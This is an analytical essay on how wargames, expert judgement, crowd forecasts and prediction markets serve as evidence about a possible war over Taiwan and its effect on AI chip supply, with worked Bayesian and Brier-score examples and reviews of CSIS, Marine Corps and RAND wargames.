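# Wargames, Expert Forecasts and Prediction Markets as Evidence About War in AI Strategy

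## What planners need to predict, and what makes a source informative

Most of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. A war there could cut the supply. Forecasts of war therefore inform decisions about where companies build chip factories, how many chips they and their governments stockpile, and when they buy. These plans take years to carry out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), Sherry Hsiao notes that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new AI computing platform, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. Hsiao doubts that new factories in the United States will make much difference before the U.S.-China AI competition reaches its decisive stage.

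Planners can find plenty of forecasts, but most are hard to use as they stand. *近半全球供應鏈高管示警 中國恐於2030年前對台動武* (何, 2026) reports on a survey of 100 senior supply-chain executives, nearly half of whom expect China to take military action against Taiwan before 2030. "Military action" could mean an invasion, a blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island, which would affect chip exports very differently. The share of executives who expect military action also isn't the probability that it will happen. Suppose 48 of the 100 answered yes. If those 48 each put the chance at 55% and the other 52 put it at 10%, the average would be about 32%. If the two groups instead put it at 90% and 45%, the average would be about 67%, but the headline would be the same.

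### Onset, course and consequence

Answering "Will there be a war?" involves predicting a war's onset (whether and when it starts), its course (how the fighting goes) and its consequence (for an AI planner, how it affects the supply of chips). People who predict one of these well may predict the others badly, as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed.

American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Vladimir Putin would order the invasion of Ukraine. But they also expected Kyiv to fall within days, the Sentinel Colorado later reported. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King pressed intelligence chiefs on why they had expected the war to be over in 14 days, according to the South China Morning Post. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, conceded that overestimates of Russian capability had been a problem.

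Analysts outside government did worse. In *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), the political scientist Peter Rutland writes that the invasion surprised the vast majority of observers, himself included. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) reviewed 181 publications and found that experts on the Russian military had also misjudged the war's course, presenting a quick and decisive Russian victory as the likely outcome with remarkable certainty. Rutland partly blames a habit of counting equipment. Analysts saw that Russia had ten aircraft for every Ukrainian one and four tanks for every Ukrainian tank, and gave too little thought to training, logistics and willingness to fight. The intelligence agencies were right about the invasion, but a planner who had therefore trusted them about Kyiv would have made a bad mistake.

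Wargames have a different gap, in that they can be evidence about the course of a war without being evidence about its onset. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the best-known public game about Taiwan. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2023), players fought out a Chinese amphibious invasion set in 2026. CSIS ran the game 24 times, and in most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing. These results are not evidence about whether China will invade, because every run starts with the invasion, and the designers warn that modelling one does not make it "inevitable or even probable". A later CSIS game about a blockade, run 26 times, has the same limit because its scenario opens after Xi Jinping, China's leader, has already decided to act (CSIS, *Report Launch*).

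Planners also need to predict a war's consequences separately from its course. In the invasion game's most likely scenario, Taiwan keeps its autonomy but is left without electricity or basic services. Chip factories can't run without electricity, so the finding that Taiwan usually holds out, though sound, doesn't mean chip production would continue.

To estimate the chance of a particular wartime loss, a planner multiplies the chance that the war starts by the chance that it would cause the loss. Suppose a planner gives a 10% chance to a blockade or invasion within five years, and a 70% chance that such an attack would stop most chip exports for a year. The 70% is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The chance of losing the chips this way is 0.10 × 0.70, or 7%. Better knowledge of the war's course might lower the 70% to 50%, which would reduce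 the product to 5%. But if the planner's estimate for onset ranges from 3% to 30%, the product ranges from about 2% to 21%. With numbers like these, a better estimate of onset would help much more than another wargame about the war's course.

### Four kinds of source

In a wargame, people, or models standing in for them, make decisions for opposing sides in a simulated conflict, under set rules and without moving real forces. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to links between causes and effects, without predicting what will happen.

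Expert judgement is the personal assessment of a specialist, such as an intelligence officer, a retired admiral or an academic. It often comes in words such as "likely", which nobody can score. *Expert Political Judgment* describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by having experts divide ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question.

A crowd forecast combines the probabilities that many people give for the same question, usually by taking the median or by giving more weight to people with good forecasting records. The question must define in advance what counts as a yes and set a deadline.

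In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as one dollar, if an event happens by a deadline and nothing otherwise. A one-dollar contract that trades at 15 cents implies a probability of roughly 15%.

Crowds and markets can in principle forecast a war's onset, course or consequences, but only if somebody writes the question. A contract on whether China will invade Taiwan by a certain date gives no direct information about chip exports.

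### How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

The evidential weight of a piece of evidence is how far it should move a reasonable person's probability for a claim. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the amount, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then

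posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a planner gives a 10% chance to a Chinese attack on Taiwan within two years. Satellite pictures then show field hospitals and blood supplies moving to the coast opposite the island. The planner judges that such movements would appear before 60% of real attacks, but also 20% of the time when no attack was coming, because large exercises look similar. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so the odds of an attack rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. If the planner had started from 1%, the same pictures would have raised the estimate only to about 3%. If the coast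 had stayed quiet instead, the ratio would have been 40/80, or one half, and the 10% would have fallen to about 5%.

The hard part is estimating the two probabilities, and the invented figures of 60% and 20% hide how uncertain such estimates are. Still, to use the rule, the planner has to ask how often the same evidence would turn up if no war were coming, a question that people who discuss war warnings tend to skip.

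Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the estimate unchanged. Much of the talk about 2027 comes close to this. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) covers remarks by General Ronald Clark, the commander of US Army Pacific, whose forces are still working towards that year. The date goes back to March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. Clark stressed that 2027 is a deadline for American readiness and that Washington does not expect an invasion then. A prudent army would prepare in this way whether or not China meant to attack, so the preparations are very weak evidence of an attack, though they might be slightly more informative if they are based on secret intelligence about Chinese intentions. Xi's reported instruction that the Chinese military be capable of action by 2027 deserves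 a ratio somewhat above 1, since a leader who planned to attack would certainly give it, but one who wanted only a credible threat would too.

The CSIS invasion game provides no evidence about whether an invasion will happen (its likelihood ratio on onset is exactly 1), because the designers put the invasion into the rules. A game can still be good evidence for other claims. Rubel describes a joint wargame which revealed that none of the American military services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. That finding was useful for budgeting, and would have been just as useful if the war in the scenario had been very improbable.

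Vivid evidence is dangerous because it can sway people far more than its likelihood ratio justifies. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, warned that concrete and personal information affects people more than abstract information that may be better evidence. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, retell how President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about a biological attack, and was more alarmed by it than by everything official sources had told him. The White House also held a bioterrorism wargame in March 1998, around when Clinton read the novel. A special cabinet meeting followed in April, and Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism.

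A novelist can write a frightening book whether or not terrorists are close to such an attack, so the novel's likelihood ratio was about 1. Clinton's response was partly defensible, though. Stories and games can bring up possibilities that a planner had never considered, and Clinton asked intelligence experts to assess whether the book was credible. Unlike the plot, their answer could be a reason to change the estimated probability of an attack.

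### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Likelihood ratios are easier to estimate for a source with a record, and judging that record requires a scoring rule. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events that a forecaster gives 20% should happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have one without the other. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes the extreme case of a forecaster who has perfect calibration but zero discrimination because they always state the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened.

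The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

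*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives a standard way to split the score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate term

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities the forecaster stated and how often the events then happened. Resolution measures how well the forecaster sorted the questions into groups in which the events happened at different rates. The base-rate term is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of questions on which the event happened, and the forecaster has no control over it. Someone who always states the correct base rate gets a Brier score equal to this term, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark that a useful forecast has to beat.

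### Why rare wars are hard to score

The benchmark becomes awkward when events are rare. Suppose five forecasters each estimate whether each of 100 crises will become a war within a year, and two of them do. One forecaster, the sorter, has some skill, and gives five crises judged dangerous a 20% chance of war each and the other 95 a 1% chance each. One of the two wars is among those five.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score, all 100 questions | Brier score, the two wars only |
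|---|---|---|---|
| "No war" | 0% every time | 0.0200 | 1.00 |
| Base rate | 2% every time | 0.0196 | 0.96 |
| Sorter | 20% on five, 1% on 95 | 0.0179 | 0.81 |
| Alarmist | 20% every time | 0.0520 | 0.64 |
| Prophet of doom | 100% every time | 0.9800 | 0.00 |

The forecaster who always answers "no war" scores 0.02, far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Yet this forecaster has no information about any of the crises and misses both wars. The sorter, whose warnings a planner could use, scores only about 0.002 better. A low Brier score on questions about war therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

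Scoring only the wars, roughly as newspapers do after one breaks out, makes matters worse, because the prophet of doom then ranks first and the alarmist second. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch and colleagues showed that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks the false alarms. Weather researchers have far more extreme events to study, but they still run into the problem. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) lists recent comparisons of forecasting models that scored only the cases in which an extreme event occurred.

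Whether a war over Taiwan happens is a single outcome, which cannot settle whether a 20% forecast was good. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of financial crises. If someone's 10% forecasts are calibrated, a crisis should occur in about 10% of the years that received one, and checking this takes many years. Over 100 separate questions, a calibrated forecaster who gave 20% each time would usually see between 12 and 28 events. With one question, the event either happens or doesn't, and both results are compatible with 20%.

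A single outcome carries some information about forecasters, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of war at 20% each year and another puts it at 5%. If war comes, the ratio is 4 in favour of the more worried forecaster. This does not prove that 20% was right, since a forecast of 90% would do even better on the same test. If a year passes in peace, the ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which should change hardly anyone's mind. Ten peaceful years in a row would favour the 5% forecaster by between five and six to one, but companies have to decide where to build their factories long before then.

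So the record has to come from other questions, such as those about elections, coups, border clashes and smaller wars. How much it proves about Taiwan depends on how similar the questions are, which has to be judged because scores don't measure it. Even a good record on a closely related question can mislead, since the agencies that foresaw the invasion of Ukraine misjudged the fighting there in the same month.

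## How a wargame produces its result

No war over Taiwan has tested a Taiwan wargame, so a planner has to judge one by how its designers made it. A sponsor asks a question, designers write a scenario and set the starting assumptions, and players choose moves. Rules or umpires then determine the results of those moves. The team may repeat the game before someone writes a report. People make choices at every stage, but few of those choices appear in a headline such as "China loses in most scenarios". The CSIS invasion game is a useful example because its designers published so many of their choices.

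### The question and the sponsor

The American Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the game. Cancian and colleagues wanted to learn whether a Chinese invasion would succeed in 2026, which variables mattered most, and how much each side would lose. They rejected existing games. Commercial designers usually give both players a path to victory, even where the real balance of forces would not. Assassin's Mace, which American war colleges use for teaching, lets an attacking fighter destroy its opponent half the time. By comparison, air forces lost less than 1% of their aircraft per sortie in most past conflicts, and about 2% in the Battle of Britain.

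Sponsors can distort a game, sometimes without meaning to. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports that a group of experienced wargamers worried more about "malign" games, which look sound but mislead a decision maker, than about useless ones. The people responsible often sincerely believe that they already know the answer. The group advised letting sponsors play the enemy side, but never their own side or the umpire.

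Rubel saw something similar at the US Naval War College in 2000. The directors of its annual Global War Game wanted fast decisions, so the small team playing the national leadership quickly approved aggressive action. The commanders under them struck first and won decisively. Afterwards the college credited the victory to computer networks that speed up command. Rubel thought the political side of the game had been too unrealistic to support any such conclusion.

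### Scenario and assumptions

The game starts after the invasion has begun, and the teams play military commanders, so no team can surrender, use nuclear weapons or stay out of the war. The designers settled the political questions beforehand and varied some of them between iterations.

The CSIS designers identified 25 uncertain variables. Even with only two possible values each, these make about 33.5 million combinations, and they had time to play the game only 24 times. For each variable they chose a "base case", the value they thought most likely after interviews and a literature review, and one or more "excursion cases", plausible alternatives to it. In the base case, Japan joins the war only if China attacks bases in Japan. In the excursion cases, Japan either fights from the first day or never fights.

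The base case assumes that the JASSM-ER, a long-range cruise missile launched from aircraft, has a modest ability to hit moving ships. Public information doesn't settle whether it can, and the assumption turned out to matter a great deal. The United States will have thousands of JASSM-ERs but only about 450 LRASMs, its purpose-built anti-ship missiles, and American players fired all the LRASMs within the first week in every iteration of the base scenario. The "most likely" result therefore depends on a capability that the designers considered highly uncertain.

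### Players and moves

Each turn stood for 3.5 days of war, which let CSIS fit several weeks of fighting into a one-day session but made the game less detailed. Players moved whole squadrons around a map of hexagons 600 km across and could not change their orders partway through a turn. Most iterations lasted about six turns, or three weeks.

The players were a mix of guests and a core group that knew the game well. Core players avoid blunders but settle into habits, while guests try things the designers would not, and most of these fail. In one iteration the Chinese player tried to both defend China's coast and invade Taiwan, and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. If CSIS had played only that iteration, this loss would have been its finding. Differences in strategy also produced most of the spread in American aircraft losses, which ranged from 90 to 774. Losses were worst when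 aggressive teams rushed reinforcements to bases close to Taiwan.

Rubel warns that players tend to take more risks than real commanders. Nobody dies in a game, and players don't have to save forces for later fighting because the game ends after the last move.

### Adjudication

Adjudication means deciding the outcome of the players' moves. Rubel distinguishes games that follow fixed rules from games in which umpires decide. An umpire who wants players to practise handling a particular situation may choose battle results that lead to it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan but cannot show who would win. CSIS used fixed rules, and relied on umpires' judgement only for moves that the designers had not foreseen.

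Cancian and colleagues wrote the rules in two ways. In the "method of history", they reasoned from past operations, using Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could land troops. In the "method of Pks", short for probability of kill, they calculated results from the performance of individual weapons.

Their rule for supersonic anti-ship missiles combines the two. About 15% of missiles fail at launch, a figure taken from the 1991 Gulf War. The defenders fire two interceptors at each of the rest, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of a hit, so 1 − 0.3², or 91%, are stopped. Another 10% miss because their guidance fails. Close-in defences and jamming defeat 70% of what remains. The chance that a missile gets through everything is

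0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. The designers then allowed for rare disasters, such as a crew that reacts too late, and put the overall average at 7.4%. For play they turned this into a table for a 20-sided die, with one roll for each salvo of 25 missiles. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, while a 20 destroys the entire group of ships. In their demonstration, 24 Chinese bombers fire four salvos at two destroyers and a cruiser. The dice show 13, 3, 15 and 2, which makes three hits, and all three ships are out of the fight.

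Of the 124 missiles fired in real combat since 1967 at warships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 hit. That rate of 27% is more than three times the base-case average, and CSIS tested a rate of 25% as an excursion. The higher rate put American ships at greater risk too, but it helped Taiwan because China has far more ships exposed. If the base-case rate is wrong, it probably favors China too much.

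Lucky dice rolls can also decide a game. Rubel recalls one at the Naval War College in which a small fleet crushed a larger one after five rolls in a row of one or two on a ten-sided die, against odds of about three thousand to one. The losing player complained, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Replaying a game corrects for lucky rolls, but not for errors in its tables.

### What happened in the 24 iterations

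| Scenario group | Iterations | What the designers assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | The most likely value for every variable | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China |
| Pessimistic | 18 | JASSM-ER cannot hit ships; in most, several further handicaps such as late American entry or a slow Taiwanese response | Three clear Chinese defeats, mostly stalemates otherwise, no Chinese victory |
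| Optimistic | 1 | Several advantages for the defenders, such as less competent Chinese landing forces | Clear Chinese defeat |
| "Taiwan stands alone" | 1 | No American or other outside help | Chinese victory after ten weeks |
| "Ragnarok" | 1 | JASSM-ER cannot hit ships, and Japan stays neutral and closes its bases to American forces | Chinese victory |

These counts follow the designers' list of iterations. Elsewhere, Cancian and colleagues mention 19 pessimistic and two optimistic iterations, which would make a total of 26, but the outcomes they give for the pessimistic group add up to only 15.

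China always got troops ashore. In the base scenario they held about 7% of the island after two weeks, with no supplies except what aircraft could drop. By then the defenders had sunk 90% of the large landing ships. In the pessimistic group the invaders held an average of 17% after three weeks. The United States lost an average of 270 aircraft in the base scenario and 484 in the pessimistic group. About nine in ten of the aircraft the defenders lost were destroyed on the ground, so giving American pilots or fighters an edge in air combat changed little.

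The staff scored each outcome when play stopped, usually long before a real campaign would have ended. After a "stalemate," the fighting could have continued for months, with Chinese engineers repairing captured ports under American bombing.

Cancian and colleagues conclude that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 would probably fail if Taiwan resists, the United States joins in fully within days, American forces can use their bases in Japan, and they have enough long-range air-launched anti-ship missiles. Because China kept failing to win, the designers created the Ragnarok scenario to find conditions under which it could succeed against an American defence. Closing the bases in Japan was enough. In that scenario, the American fleet made a last attempt to relieve Taiwan and lost most of its ships.

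Classified American games reportedly go much worse for the United States than those run by Cancian and colleagues, who offer what they call informed guesses about why. Some official games have short turns and cover only the first days, before American reinforcements arrive. Others test plans under deliberately harsh conditions, or aim to shake officers out of complacency. These explanations are convincing because they allow both sets of results to be right.

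The remaining explanations imply mistakes in the classified games. Models built from weapons data may make a landing look too quick, umpires may be biased, and analysts may assume near-perfect performance by China while underrating their own side. Chinese deception might also inflate the estimates. Outsiders can't check any of this, but secret data isn't always better. One American air-to-air missile had a 92% hit rate in classified tests and 13% in Vietnam.

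### The blockade game

In 2025 CSIS published a game about a blockade of Taiwan, with largely the same designers. *Lights Out?* (Cancian and Heginbotham) reports 26 iterations. The scenario begins in 2028 and varies along two scales. China's actions range from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on American and Japanese forces, and the response ranges from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. At the launch, CSIS briefers described 24 of the 26 iterations: 19 in which the designers fixed both sides' level of escalation, and five "free-play" iterations in which the teams chose it themselves.

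Each turn represents a week, and a full iteration covers 20 weeks. The designers first calculate which merchant ships are available, then how many get through, and then how their cargo affects Taiwan, especially its electricity supply. The players see the results and give orders for the next week.

If no supplies reach Taiwan, it runs out of coal in week nine and electricity production falls to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. In one iteration, American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys while China attacked from offshore. Electricity fell to 35% and then recovered fully by the end, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost and there were thousands of casualties. These figures are more useful than the invasion game's results to an AI planner worried about power for chip factories.

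Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that teams in the free-play iterations were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway, and two of the five games turned into full-scale wars. In others the players found a way to stop. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude that a blockade would bring Beijing substantial losses and risks. The games support that conclusion as a warning about how such crises can develop, but two wars in five games do not imply a 40% chance of war. Even if the five games had been random draws from real blockades, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 85%. They were not random draws, and the invasion game shows why that matters more than the small number of games.

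### Why a count of wins is not a probability

China failed to win 22 of the 24 invasion iterations (92%). That percentage depends on how often the designers chose to play each scenario, not on how likely each scenario is, so it isn't an estimate of Taiwan's chance of surviving an invasion. The designers ran 18 pessimistic iterations to test how robust China's poor results in the base scenario were. They ran "Taiwan stands alone" once because one play was enough to show what would happen.

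Suppose two planners accept every result CSIS obtained but disagree about which scenario a real war would resemble. Only one of them is confident that the United States would fight and could use its bases in Japan.

| | Share of CSIS iterations | Planner A's weight | Planner B's weight | Clear Chinese defeats in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12.5% | 50% | 25% | 2 of 3 |
| Pessimistic | 75% | 30% | 25% | 3 of 18 |
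| Optimistic | 4.2% | 10% | 5% | 1 of 1 |
| Taiwan stands alone | 4.2% | 5% | 35% | 0 of 1 |
| Ragnarok | 4.2% | 5% | 10% | 0 of 1 |
| **Chance of a clear Chinese defeat** | **25%** | **48%** | **26%** | |
| **Chance that China does not win** | **92%** | **90%** | **55%** | |

For planner A, the chance of a clear Chinese defeat is 0.50 × 2/3 + 0.30 × 3/18 + 0.10 × 1, or 48%. That is nearly twice the raw count, though both figures come from the same games. Planner B's chance of a clear defeat matches the raw count, but B thinks China is much more likely to win than it suggests. The table also overstates how much the games show, because it treats one play of a scenario as settling what would happen in that scenario.

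Planner B's 35% for Taiwan standing alone can follow from a much lower initial estimate that the United States would stay out. The games leave out China's decision to attack, and China would be more likely to attack if it expected the United States to stay out. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 15% chance that the United States would stay out, and that China is three times as likely to attack in that case. Given an attack, the odds that Taiwan is alone rise from 15:85 to 45:85, or about 35%. If China times its attack well, the wars that happen will look worse for Taiwan than the average possible war.

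Repeating a wargame also adds less evidence than it seems to, because the iterations share rules. In 22 of them the United States fought and could use its bases in Japan, and China won none. If each of the 22 were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favour of the claim that such a defence would hold, the combined ratio would be about 7,500, which is unreasonably high. If the designers have misjudged how fast China can unload ships, for example, the mistake affects all 22.

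It is better to treat the 22 plays as a single piece of evidence and ask how likely their results would be if China would in fact win. Suppose the games would turn out this way 90% of the time if the defence would really hold, and 30% of the time if it would not, because of some error in the rules. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so a planner who started out 50% confident that the defence would hold should move to 75%. The 30% depends on the quality of the rules, and playing another 50 games with the same rules would hardly reduce it.

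Shared players cause the same problem. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more games it appeared in. The same senior experts attended game after game and made the same comments, so their opinions gained weight without new evidence. Rubel advises using several games to build up a picture of a problem, but attaching no significance to how many times something happens.

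### Can a wargame predict anything?

Wargamers commonly say that games don't predict. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a short explainer from the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, says that games cannot show what will happen in a war but can help explain why one outcome or another came about.

Rubel questions the common view, arguing that knowledge from a game is valid only if it helps people solve real-world problems, which for most games means problems in a future war. A commander who learns from a game that a plan exposes the supply ships, and changes the plan, is assuming that the original plan would also expose them in the war. To that extent, valid knowledge has to be predictive. Rubel still denies that a game can truly predict a war, because thousands of small accidents that no decision maker controls affect the outcome.

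Cancian and colleagues are in the same position. They call their method "not predictive", yet they conclude that China is unlikely to succeed if four conditions hold, and they urge the Pentagon to buy more anti-ship missiles. The conclusion is a conditional forecast, and the advice makes sense only if that forecast is informative about a real war. The disclaimer is fair for details such as the number of carriers sunk, but a planner still needs to ask how likely the main conclusion is to be true.

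Some of the findings should carry over to a real war better than others. Cancian and colleagues distinguish between insights from the play and insights from the models behind it. The vulnerability of aircraft parked in the open depends on the number of Chinese missiles, the area they can cover and the parking space available, which analysts can estimate without a game. The finding that China would land in the south, as it did in 21 of the 24 iterations, depends much more on players' guesses about how Chinese commanders think.

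Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, are more hopeful about prediction. They accept that a single game shows only one possible future, but suggest that a large set of repeated games could reveal the most likely one. This seems too strong, because many repetitions would show how often players of that kind act a certain way under those rules. Predicting a real war from that would still require an argument that the players resemble the leaders and the rules resemble the fighting.

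### Tests of validity

The working group that Downes-Martin and colleagues describe looked mainly at process. It called a game valid only if the sponsor's objectives suit gaming and drive the design, the players follow the design, and the report is honest and complete. The sponsor also had to accept the game as valid, which is odd given the group's fear of sponsors. The group called these conditions necessary but insufficient, and a game could meet them all while using a badly wrong missile table.

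PolicyEd sets further criteria for a wargame. Players should find the game believable enough to act as they would in real life. They should also resemble the real decision makers, which is hard for a Washington think tank because it cannot recruit China's top commanders. The game should have enough players and iterations to rule out a fluke, its scenario should not push players towards one answer, and its records should show why things happened. The invasion game does well on iterations and on openness about its assumptions.

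Goldblum and Reddie want wargames to work like experiments. For example, to learn whether hypersonic missiles make nuclear war more likely, researchers would run one set of games with the missiles and another without, keep everything else the same, and assign players to the two sets at random. They also want other teams to be able to repeat the games.

By this standard the invasion game is weak. The closest it comes to a controlled comparison is between the three base iterations and the four that changed only the assumption about the JASSM-ER missile. The base iterations produced two clear Chinese defeats and one stalemate leaning against China. Cancian and colleagues summarise three of the other four, which produced one clear defeat and two such stalemates. The designers treated the assumption as critical, but the results differ by only one game in three, which could easily be due to luck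 or a different player. Most other iterations changed several things at once. Cancian and colleagues don't claim to have isolated causes, and they base their belief that the missile matters on how the campaigns unfolded as well as on the scores.

The rules also changed slightly during the project. For instance, the designers added US submarines in the Philippine Sea after guests with experience in the Pacific pointed out that the Navy always keeps some there. Outsiders can check many of the numbers but couldn't rerun the game exactly from the published report, because one of the designers holds a security clearance and some of the models had to stay private until officials had reviewed them.

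## How past wargames compare with the wars that followed

Checks on a game's design can show that its makers were careful, but not that they were right. A few games can also be compared with a real war, because the war they portrayed, or one like it, later broke out. The comparison is between what the players or designers expected about the war's onset, course or consequences and what happened. Like the CSIS games, these games rarely address whether war will break out.

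### The Marine Corps University game on Ukraine

The US Marine Corps University held a four-day game about a Russian attack on Ukraine in the two weeks before the real attack. *The Wargame Before the War* (Lacey, Barrick and Barrick, 2022), published on 2 March, when the war was a week old, compared the two. The comparison was not independent, because one author had run the game and the other two had played Russia and Ukraine.

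| | In the game | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | One Russian army passed north of Kharkiv towards the bend of the Dnieper River while another closed on the city | Much the same in the first four days |
| South | The attack out of Crimea advanced fastest and reached the Kherson area | Much the same |
| Kyiv | Russian troops came south from Belarus on both sides of the Dnieper | The same, with a harder push west of the river |
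| First day's air and missile strikes | All aimed at Ukraine's air force and air defences | About as many strikes, spread over many kinds of target |
| Timing | Several days of strikes before the main ground attack | Strikes and ground attack together |
| Ukrainian air force | Virtually wiped out by day three, at a cost of 30 to 40 Russian aircraft | Still flying a reported 30 or more sorties a day on day five |
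| Donbas front | Ukraine pulled most of its troops back to the Dnieper and lost at least six battalions on the way | Ukraine stayed and fought |

Lacey and colleagues most emphasize the ground attack, where they see "uncanny accuracy". But a match is impressive only if a worse game would probably have missed it, and the Russian axes of attack were fairly easy to guess. Russia had massed its troops in plain view for months, and the terrain offers few routes. For example, only two bridges cross the southern stretch of the Dnieper.

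Suppose a good game would get the axes of advance right 90% of the time and a mediocre one 70%. Getting them right has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favour of the game being good. The air war was a harder test. If a good game would have had Ukraine's air force survive the first days 60% of the time and a mediocre one 20%, the game's failure to predict that survival has a ratio of 0.40/0.80, or 0.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.64, so a planner should trust the game slightly less than before. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make the axes stronger evidence than the air war.

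Lacey and colleagues have a partial defence, because the Russian players concentrated their strikes and the real Russian command did not. The war therefore doesn't show what concentrated strikes would have done. However, the strikes in the game also caught much of the Ukrainian air force on the ground, whereas Ukraine had moved many of its aircraft before the real attack.

The game deserves more credit for another match with the war. Its Russian player used only a fraction of the available firepower and spared Ukraine's regional headquarters so that they could pass on an order to surrender if the government fell. The Kremlin seems to have reasoned in much the same way, though many Western observers had expected Russia to open with an overwhelming bombardment. This was hard to foresee, given how badly the experts in O'Brien and Cohen's review misjudged the fighting. The game also ended with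 the defences north of Kyiv unbroken, contrary to what American intelligence agencies expected.

Lacey and colleagues scored the game generously, though. They write that almost everything in the war either happened in the game or came up in the players' discussions. Players discuss many possibilities in four days, some of them contradictory, so this rule will produce few misses. They also scored the game too early, counting reports of Ukrainian units retreating from the Donbas with heavy losses as confirmation, but Ukraine never withdrew to the Dnieper.

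About a month into the war, the team reopened the game, with each turn now covering three months. They published the result through the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, before the year's outcome could be known. The players at first expected Russia to wear down Ukraine's army within four months and occupy the whole country. Tallying losses and playing through the summer led them to predict instead that Russia would be unable to take Kyiv or Odesa and would struggle to take Kharkiv. They expected a stalemate over the next twelve months, with Ukraine too weak to retake lost territory.

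Russia took none of the three cities. But in September 2022 Ukraine recaptured most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region, and in November Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson. The players gave no probabilities. If they had given a 90% chance that Russia would take none of the three cities and a 90% chance that Ukraine would retake no large area, their Brier scores would have been 0.01 and 0.81. The average, 0.41, is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to both questions.

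Two questions are too few to prove much, and the players' change of mind may matter more than the score. The game moved them from expecting a Russian conquest to expecting a long war, which was much closer to what happened. Few other games in the record include any account of what the players believed beforehand. But the article ends with a hedge, suggesting that it may be time to discuss an "unambiguous Ukrainian battlefield victory", so a sympathetic reader could credit the team with predicting almost any outcome short of a Russian triumph.

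### RAND's review of its Baltic games

RAND, an American research organisation, spent years running wargames in which Russia attacked the NATO members Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In the results it published in 2016, Russian forces always reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. In mid-2022 a group of RAND wargamers met to compare such games with the war in Ukraine. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) summarises their conclusions.

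Russia has not attacked the Baltic states, so the war in Ukraine can be used to test the assumptions of these games but not their results. Several assumptions held up poorly. Russian units had supply problems from very early in the war, which raises doubts about whether they could sustain a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals. They were worse trained and equipped than the wargamers had assumed, and could not do on a large scale what they had done on a small scale in Syria and the Donbas. NATO countries also helped Ukraine energetically, even though it was not a member.

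Gentile and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the Russian plan. Moscow expected Ukraine to collapse and did not prepare for serious resistance, whereas the Baltic games were based on the assumption that it would prepare properly for a war against NATO. The researchers warn against counting on Moscow to repeat this mistake. Their advice is sensible, but it also suits them because they are reviewing their own games. A better plan would have eased the supply problems, but the troops would still have lacked training and equipment.

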